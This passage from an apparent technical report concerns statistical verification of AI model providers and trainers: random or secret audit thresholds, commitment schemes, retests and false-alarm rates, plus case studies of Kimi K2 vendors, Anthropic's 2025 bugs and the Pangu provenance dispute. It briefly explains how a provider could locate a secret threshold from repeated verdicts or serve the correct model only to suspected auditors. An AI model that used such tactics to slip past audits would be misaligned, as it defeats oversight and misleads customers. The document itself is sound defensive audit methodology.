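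Their proof assumes that people always prefer the manipulation that harms accuracy most. Cheaters do, but honest people may also adjust their results to pass, which makes the classification more accurate. This paper and Braverman and Garg's both judge a classifier largely by its overall accuracy, which treats a false accusation as no worse than a miss. Both papers also concern people who disguise a fixed quality, whereas a provider decides how much to cheat. The theorems therefore show that randomness can help against people who know the rules, but not how much it would reduce a verifier's false alarms.

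Experiments on other problems give some support. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) tested randomized classifiers on spam, malicious PDF files and handwritten digits. These classifiers balanced detection against false alarms better than earlier classifiers designed to resist attack, even against attacks the designers hadn't anticipated. Attackers who don't know exactly which classifier they face have to alter each message or file more heavily to evade detection as often.

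### Random thresholds and secret ones

A threshold can be random without being secret. In *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026), a detector of hidden transmissions draws a new threshold for each block of signals. The senders know the probability of every threshold but not which one the detector has drawn. A *secret* threshold is one that the verifier chooses once, reuses and never publishes.

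Secrecy protects a fixed threshold only until it leaks. Braverman and Garg consider secrecy impractical because some information always gets out over time. Even without a leak, a provider can learn the threshold from repeated verdicts. If it can control its score and knows that the threshold is between 2 and 4, it can locate the threshold to within 0.02 using seven verdicts. Penalties discourage this, but a reseller who can open new accounts under other names may not mind losing a few.

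When the verifier draws a new threshold for every audit, a provider learns nothing useful from past verdicts, because the probabilities are already public. A provider that passes with a deviation of 3 has the same 50% risk of failing the next audit at that deviation, and a 1.6% chance of passing six audits in a row.

Secrecy also harms honest parties. Geary and Gouk describe work by Ghalme and colleagues, who found that hiding a classifier can make it considerably less accurate under certain assumptions, because people have to guess what it requires. An honest provider who can't test its equipment against the threshold may buy better hardware than it needs, or turn down the contract. If the verifier accuses it, the provider will find it hard to prepare a defence without knowing the threshold, and can't check whether the verifier applied the same one to its competitors or chose the number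 after seeing the score.

A published random rule avoids these problems but treats providers with identical results differently. In the example, about 45 of 1,000 honest providers score between 2 and 4, and the random draw flags about eight of them. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical features. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that existing regulations may prohibit random classifiers and suggest that regulators may need to reconsider those regulations.

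The objection to unequal treatment is strong for accusations. A score of 3 is equally good evidence of tampering whether the verifier draws a threshold of 2.9 or 3.1. The draw influences how future cheaters behave, but it is not evidence of what this provider did, so it should not decide whether someone publicly accuses the provider of dishonesty.

### Reveal the draw later, or randomize the retest

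If the parties do agree to a random threshold, the provider needs proof that the verifier didn't choose it after seeing the score. The verifier can publish a hash of the threshold, as a trainer does with its checkpoints, before the work begins. The verifier must hash the threshold together with a long random string, and reveal both after the provider has handed over its results. Without the string, a cheater could hash all 201 two-decimal thresholds between 2 and 4 and see which one matched.

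This proves that the verifier didn't change the threshold, but not that it drew the threshold fairly. A verifier who disliked a particular provider could pick 2. To prevent this, the parties can combine the verifier's hidden number with a value that a public randomness beacon publishes after the provider has committed to its results. For example, if the hidden number is 0.70 and the beacon gives 0.55, they add up to 1.25. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.25, which puts the threshold a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, at 2.5. Neither party can control the result if at least one of the two numbers is random and unpredictable.

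A verifier who dislikes the outcome might refuse to reveal its threshold, so a refusal should count as a pass for the party being audited. Each audit also needs a newly drawn threshold, because a revealed one is no longer uncertain. This procedure solves the commitment problem that Braverman and Garg identified, since the verifier can't return to a fixed rule unnoticed.

To remove the unequal treatment, the verifier can use the draw to decide who gets a second check, and base any accusation on a fixed, public threshold for that check. With a range of 2 to 4, about 8.5 of every 1,000 honest providers would face a second check. If that check wrongly fails 1% of honest providers, independently of the original score, the verifier would accuse about one honest provider in 12,000.

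The cheater still has a reason to stop at 2 if the retest is good enough. If the retest catches all deviations above 4 but only 90% of those between 2 and 4, a penalty worth 0.22 units of deviation is enough to keep the limit at 2.

Braverman and Garg give another reason to move the randomness out of the verdict. An institution can more easily commit to using noisier information than to ignoring information it already has. In some of their examples, a fixed rule is more accurate when applied to a noisy version of each person's feature than to the exact one, because the noise makes manipulation less rewarding. A verifier can likewise keep one public threshold for everyone but make scores harder to predict by choosing prompts or segments at random.

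Random selection adds little uncertainty for a cheater who deviates by the same amount everywhere, so the retest should examine something different from the original check. For example, the verifier could re-execute many new segments on the provider's own type of GPU and add up the signed discrepancies. Using the same type of GPU removes much of the variation between honest deployments.

If such a retest is easy to run, the verifier can skip the draw and retest everyone who scores above 2. That would affect about 46 honest providers in 1,000 instead of eight or nine, but providers with the same score would always be treated the same way.

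## Turn a flag into an accusation that can be defended

After a flag, the verifier should preserve the evidence, repeat the test on fresh data, replay the work on different hardware, check for ordinary explanations, and invite a reply before deciding whether to accuse. The order matters because a provider who hears of the flag before the retest can quietly correct its service, and a verifier who publishes before hearing the reply will find it hard to back down.

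### From the flag to the reply

The verifier should archive every request and answer with its time, along with the settings the provider declared, the scoring code, and hashes of the reference model and software. The archive should include the tests the provider passed. Publishing a hash of the whole archive proves that it existed by the publication date.

For an AI service, these records may be the only evidence about the past. Anthropic reported on 12 September 2025 that it had deployed mitigations for the bugs that had caused its models' poor answers, five days before it announced its full explanation. A customer who retested after that date might have found nothing wrong, but that would not have shown that the August answers were sound. A training run is easier to revisit, because the verifier can draw new segments from the checkpoints the trainer committed to.

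The retest should compute the same score as the original test and compare it with a threshold fixed beforehand. The verifier should also use only the fresh data to estimate the size of the departure, because scores that crossed a threshold are usually too high by luck. In the standard example with μ = 1, tampered scores above 2.33 average about 2.8, nearly three times the true shift.

Next, the verifier replays the flagged work on the type of hardware the accused party declares, and on at least one other type. If the discrepancy disappears on the declared hardware, rounding probably explains it. If it persists on every type tested, the cause may still be software. The verifier can also imitate the suspected tampering, for example by rounding the weights to 4 bits, and compare the scores. A match doesn't prove tampering, because in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, honest HuggingFace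 runs produced more extreme token scores than 4-bit weights did.

A discrepancy may have an ordinary explanation, such as an outdated prompt template, different default settings, a faulty parser, a mislabelled model or a mistake in the verifier's own reference copy. The accused party may know of others. Its reply is most useful if it includes a prediction that outsiders can check. For example, a provider who blames a bug can say which requests it affected, and the discrepancy should appear in those requests and disappear after the repair. Without such a check, outsiders have to trust the explanation, and by then they may be unwilling to. Fortune (2026) quoted users of Anthropic's coding tool who felt misled by the company's response to their complaints, including one who still had doubts after reading its explanation.

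Someone other than the person who raised the flag should make the decision, as TAO's committee does for disputed operators.

### Failing twice for the same reason

If two tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest provider fails both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Requiring two failures also lowers the detection rate, from 75% to 56% in the standard example with μ = 3 and a threshold of 2.33.

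The 0.01% is correct only if every honest provider has the same 1% chance of failing. Suppose that the rate *r* differs between providers and averages α, and that each provider's two results are independent given its rate. Then

P(an honest provider fails both) = average of r² = α² + variance of r.

The variance can be much larger than α², as these examples show.

| Honest providers | Fail one test | Fail both |
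|---|---|---|
| All fail 1% of the time | 1% | 0.01% |
| One in 100 fails half the time, the others 0.5% of the time | 1% | 0.25% |
| One in 100 always fails, the others never | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the retest clears nobody, because the provider with unusual hardware fails on fresh data for the same reason as before. An accuser who multiplied the two rates would overstate the evidence a hundredfold. A second test helps most when it isn't affected by the ordinary causes that could make an honest party fail the first. For example, replaying the work on the declared hardware keeps rounding differences between machines from affecting the result. But a second score that depends on the same prompt template as the first can fail for the same ordinary reason.

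### Difference, breach and intent

People may take a high score to support any of three claims:

- *Difference*: the output departs from the honest baseline by more than noise would explain.
- *Breach*: the trainer or provider did not follow the agreed procedure.
- *Intent*: the trainer or provider broke the agreement on purpose.

Statistical tests most directly address whether a model differs from its baseline. Whether a difference breaches the agreement also depends on the agreement's wording and on whether the baseline covered every deployment the agreement permits. Intent depends on what people knew and wanted, and Cen and Alur note that audits limited to a system's inputs and outputs cannot show what its developers intended.

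Suppose a verifier is 99.9% sure there is a difference, 60% sure that such a difference would be a breach, and 30% sure that such a breach would be deliberate. The probability of a deliberate breach is then about 18%. Collecting a million more answers could raise the 99.9%, but that probability would still be about 18%.

This report uses "tampering" to mean any undeclared departure, whatever the motive, but most readers of a public charge will take the word as an allegation of dishonesty. An accuser should therefore state which of the three claims they are making.

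### Kimi K2 and the vendors who fell short

In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI began publishing comparisons of the companies that serve its open-weight model Kimi K2. It did so because performance varied between vendors and customers had no easy way to check it, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The comparisons cover *tool calls*, the structured requests a model makes to run a search or another program. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a vendor the official set of prompts, then checks its tool calls and the reason each answer ended against results from Moonshot's own service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity.

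A customer who suspected those vendors of serving a cheaper model could have been wrong, because an unaltered model can also perform poorly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran the official weights on vLLM, with nothing swapped or quantized. On about 4,000 requests, this copy made 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service.

The developer traced the failures to three incompatibilities. vLLM discarded a setting that the prompt template needed, so the prompt lacked the marker for the start of the model's answer. It also converted empty messages into a format that the template inserted into the prompt as stray text. And its parser rejected tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format. After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000.

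More than 300 invalid calls remained, some to tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can produce, and also tidies up identifiers in earlier messages. The reference therefore included software beyond the published weights. A vendor who promised only to run those weights could keep that promise and still differ from the reference.

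Such a vendor would also fail again on fresh prompts, since the template would still be wrong. The vLLM experiment shows that a low score could not identify a dishonest vendor, though some low-scoring vendors may have been dishonest.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published later with the model Kimi K2.6, attributes a significant portion of the anomalies users had reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot also found widespread gaps between other companies' services and its own. It now checks the settings before running any benchmark, works with the developers of serving software to fix faults, and gives vendors early access for testing, and it plans to maintain a public leaderboard. These measures address the gaps without requiring anyone to prove a motive.

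### Anthropic's bugs

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bugs intermittently degraded answers in August and early September, and that the problem first looked like normal variation. Karvonen and colleagues write that one bug stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens. English prompts sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious syntax errors.

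A verifier who could replay the sampling would have had strong evidence of a difference. If the company had agreed to a particular sampling procedure, the verifier could also have shown that the company broke that agreement. The evidence on intent is the company's denial, quoted by Willison, which rules out reductions "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

Customers could test part of that statement by comparing scores from busy and quiet hours. Larger discrepancies at busy hours would be only weak evidence against it, because batch sizes also change with load and affect rounding. A bug in the software that distributes requests could produce the same pattern. To distinguish a bug from a policy, an investigator would need records of configuration changes and who approved them.

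### Pangu and the spread of attention weights

In mid-2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model by *upcycling* Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling converts a finished model into a mixture-of-experts model and trains it further.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Every layer of a language model has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each type of matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of its numbers in every layer, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and measured its correlation with the matching curve from the other model. Between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations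 lay between 0.3 and 0.7. Known descendants, including an upcycled one, had curves much like their parents'.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend platform and had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code. Shared code would not explain similar weights, so that part of the reply did not address the statistical evidence. The news site The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

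The accusation lacked a false-alarm rate. Twelve models form 66 pairs, which leaves 65 to compare with the accused pair. Those 65 were not independent, since each model appears in 11 pairs, and some paired models from the same family. Even 65 independent pairs of unrelated models, all with lower scores, would have supported only the claim that the false-alarm rate was below about 4.5%. A standard p-value for the correlation would not help either, because it tests whether the true correlation is zero, and unrelated models typically score well above zero.

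Later tests of Yoon and colleagues' statistic gave mixed results. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) tested it on a benchmark of related and unrelated models, where it detected 99.2% of the related ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found it much less reliable on small models that they trained themselves. They compared a base model with its own descendants and with models that had started from different random weights, after further training on the same new data.

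| Further training on | True descendant | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| Computer code | 0.489 | 0.445 |

An unrelated model therefore scored higher than Pangu, and a true descendant scored far lower. This doesn't refute the accusation, because these models had only 12 layers, and Yoon and colleagues warn that their method may fail below one billion parameters. On larger models, Li and colleagues found that all five descendants of Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.948. But the small models show that shared training data can make unrelated models match, and the accusers should have tested for this on large models trained on similar data.

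A correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to ask Huawei for Pangu's early checkpoints and training records. It could not support the further conclusions Yoon and colleagues drew, that reporting was fabricated and that the model's main contributors probably knew about the misconduct. They offered commercial pressure as a motive, but many companies face such pressure. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models of unclear origin, and say their method is not designed for direct accusations.

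### What a report must contain

A reader can judge an accusation only if the report behind it includes the facts listed in the table below. The last column applies the list to the paper on Pangu.

| Item | What to state | The Pangu paper |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The honest or unrelated cases, with their hardware and settings | Twelve models, most pairs between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Exclusions | Every case or measurement left out, with the reason | Prefers attention matrices to values that a copier could easily alter |
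| Number of tests | All parties, scores and repetitions, including unpublished ones | No total or correction |
| Threshold | Its value and when the verifier fixed it | No number, only "high correlation" |
| False-alarm rate | The estimate and its upper bound | None |
| Effect size | How large the departure is | Correlation of 0.927 |
| Likelihood ratio | The evidence under honesty and under a named alternative | None |

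Effect size measures how large a departure is, while the likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence for it is. With enough data, a verifier can be almost certain of a departure too small for any customer to notice. Zhang and Goldstein retrained a small Qwen model with a new vocabulary and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ when testing whether it was related to the original. That test covers only whether the weights could have come from unrelated starting points, not whether a licence allowed the reuse. The p-value also leaves out human error. If there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody compared the wrong files and got a match as a result, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 1,000.

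In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool for tracing a model's ancestry, which they designed partly in response to the Pangu dispute. They treat a false accusation as the worst error the tool can make. The tool prints the scores of unrelated models beside every result, names no parent when the evidence is inconclusive, and reports a match as "statistically consistent with derivation". Anyone can repeat the calculation from public data, which no neutral party could do during the dispute.

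The tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its benchmark and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. The clean-record formula puts the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 2.8%, but the bound should be somewhat higher because many of the comparisons share a model. A report should quote that bound, since "zero false positives" suggests a stronger guarantee. Bin Adil and Aamir say that the result means no errors occurred at this scale and doesn't rule them out.

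### The prosecutor's fallacy

The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to treat the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent as the probability that the accused is innocent. In the trial of Sally Clark, jurors could easily have taken the figure of 1 in 73 million as the chance that she was innocent. Comparing that figure with the crude figure for a double murder, and assuming no other explanation was possible, gives a probability of innocence of about 58%.

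The witness had calculated that figure by squaring the probability of a single death, roughly 1 in 8,500, as if the two deaths were independent. But a genetic or environmental cause could affect both children in a family. An accuser who squares a provider's 1% false-alarm rate can make the same mistake.

The wording of a report can prevent the fallacy. "An honest provider would score this high in one audit out of 10,000" describes the test and should not be reworded as "there is one chance in 10,000 that this provider is honest", which is a claim about the provider. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the evidence as worthless because one in 10,000 honest providers would score this high. A score that is much more probable under tampering than under honesty still raises the odds of tampering, whatever they were before.

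### Match the evidence to the consequence

Asking a provider to explain a result does less harm than withholding its payment, and a public charge does the most, so the cost rule sets a different standard for each step. Suppose asking for an explanation is justified when the probability of the relevant claim exceeds 10%, withholding payment when it exceeds 90%, and making a public charge when it exceeds 99%. With a 1% prior and μ = 3, these standards correspond to the following values.

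| Consequence | Claim to establish | Likelihood ratio needed | Score in the standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Difference | 11 | 2.30 |
| Withheld payment | Breach | 891 | 3.76 |
| Public charge of breach | Breach | 9,801 | 4.56 |
| Public charge of dishonesty | Intent | No score is enough | – |

The scores assume that the honest baseline gives the correct probabilities for ordinary explanations. If the verifier has not ruled out a bad template or unfamiliar hardware, a score of 4.56 justifies only an inquiry.

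Many current tests are suitable for that first step. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the first token of their answers. At the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates are equal, both are 7.3%, so a flag multiplies the odds that a model's claimed identity is false by about 13. This raises a 1% prior to about 11%, which is enough to ask a question but far too little to withhold money. The estimate's 27,060 comparisons between different models are not independent, because they all pair the same 165 models. The method also placed a documented descendant of Llama closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, so an accuser relying on it could have named the wrong parent.

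Before withholding payment, the verifier should give the provider a chance to reply and get a second result that would not have the same ordinary explanation as the first. Holding the money in escrow limits the harm if the provider turns out to be right. The contract can allow this for any breach, so the parties don't have to argue about motive.

A public charge needs all of this and a report that others can reproduce. Publishing a vendor's scores, as Moonshot does, accuses nobody but can still drive customers away, so the publisher should list the known ordinary causes of low scores beside them. A charge of dishonesty also needs evidence from outside the test, such as internal messages, purchase records for a cheaper model, or a configuration that served the right model only to suspected auditors. If later evidence clears the accused, the verifier should publish the correction as prominently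 as the charge.
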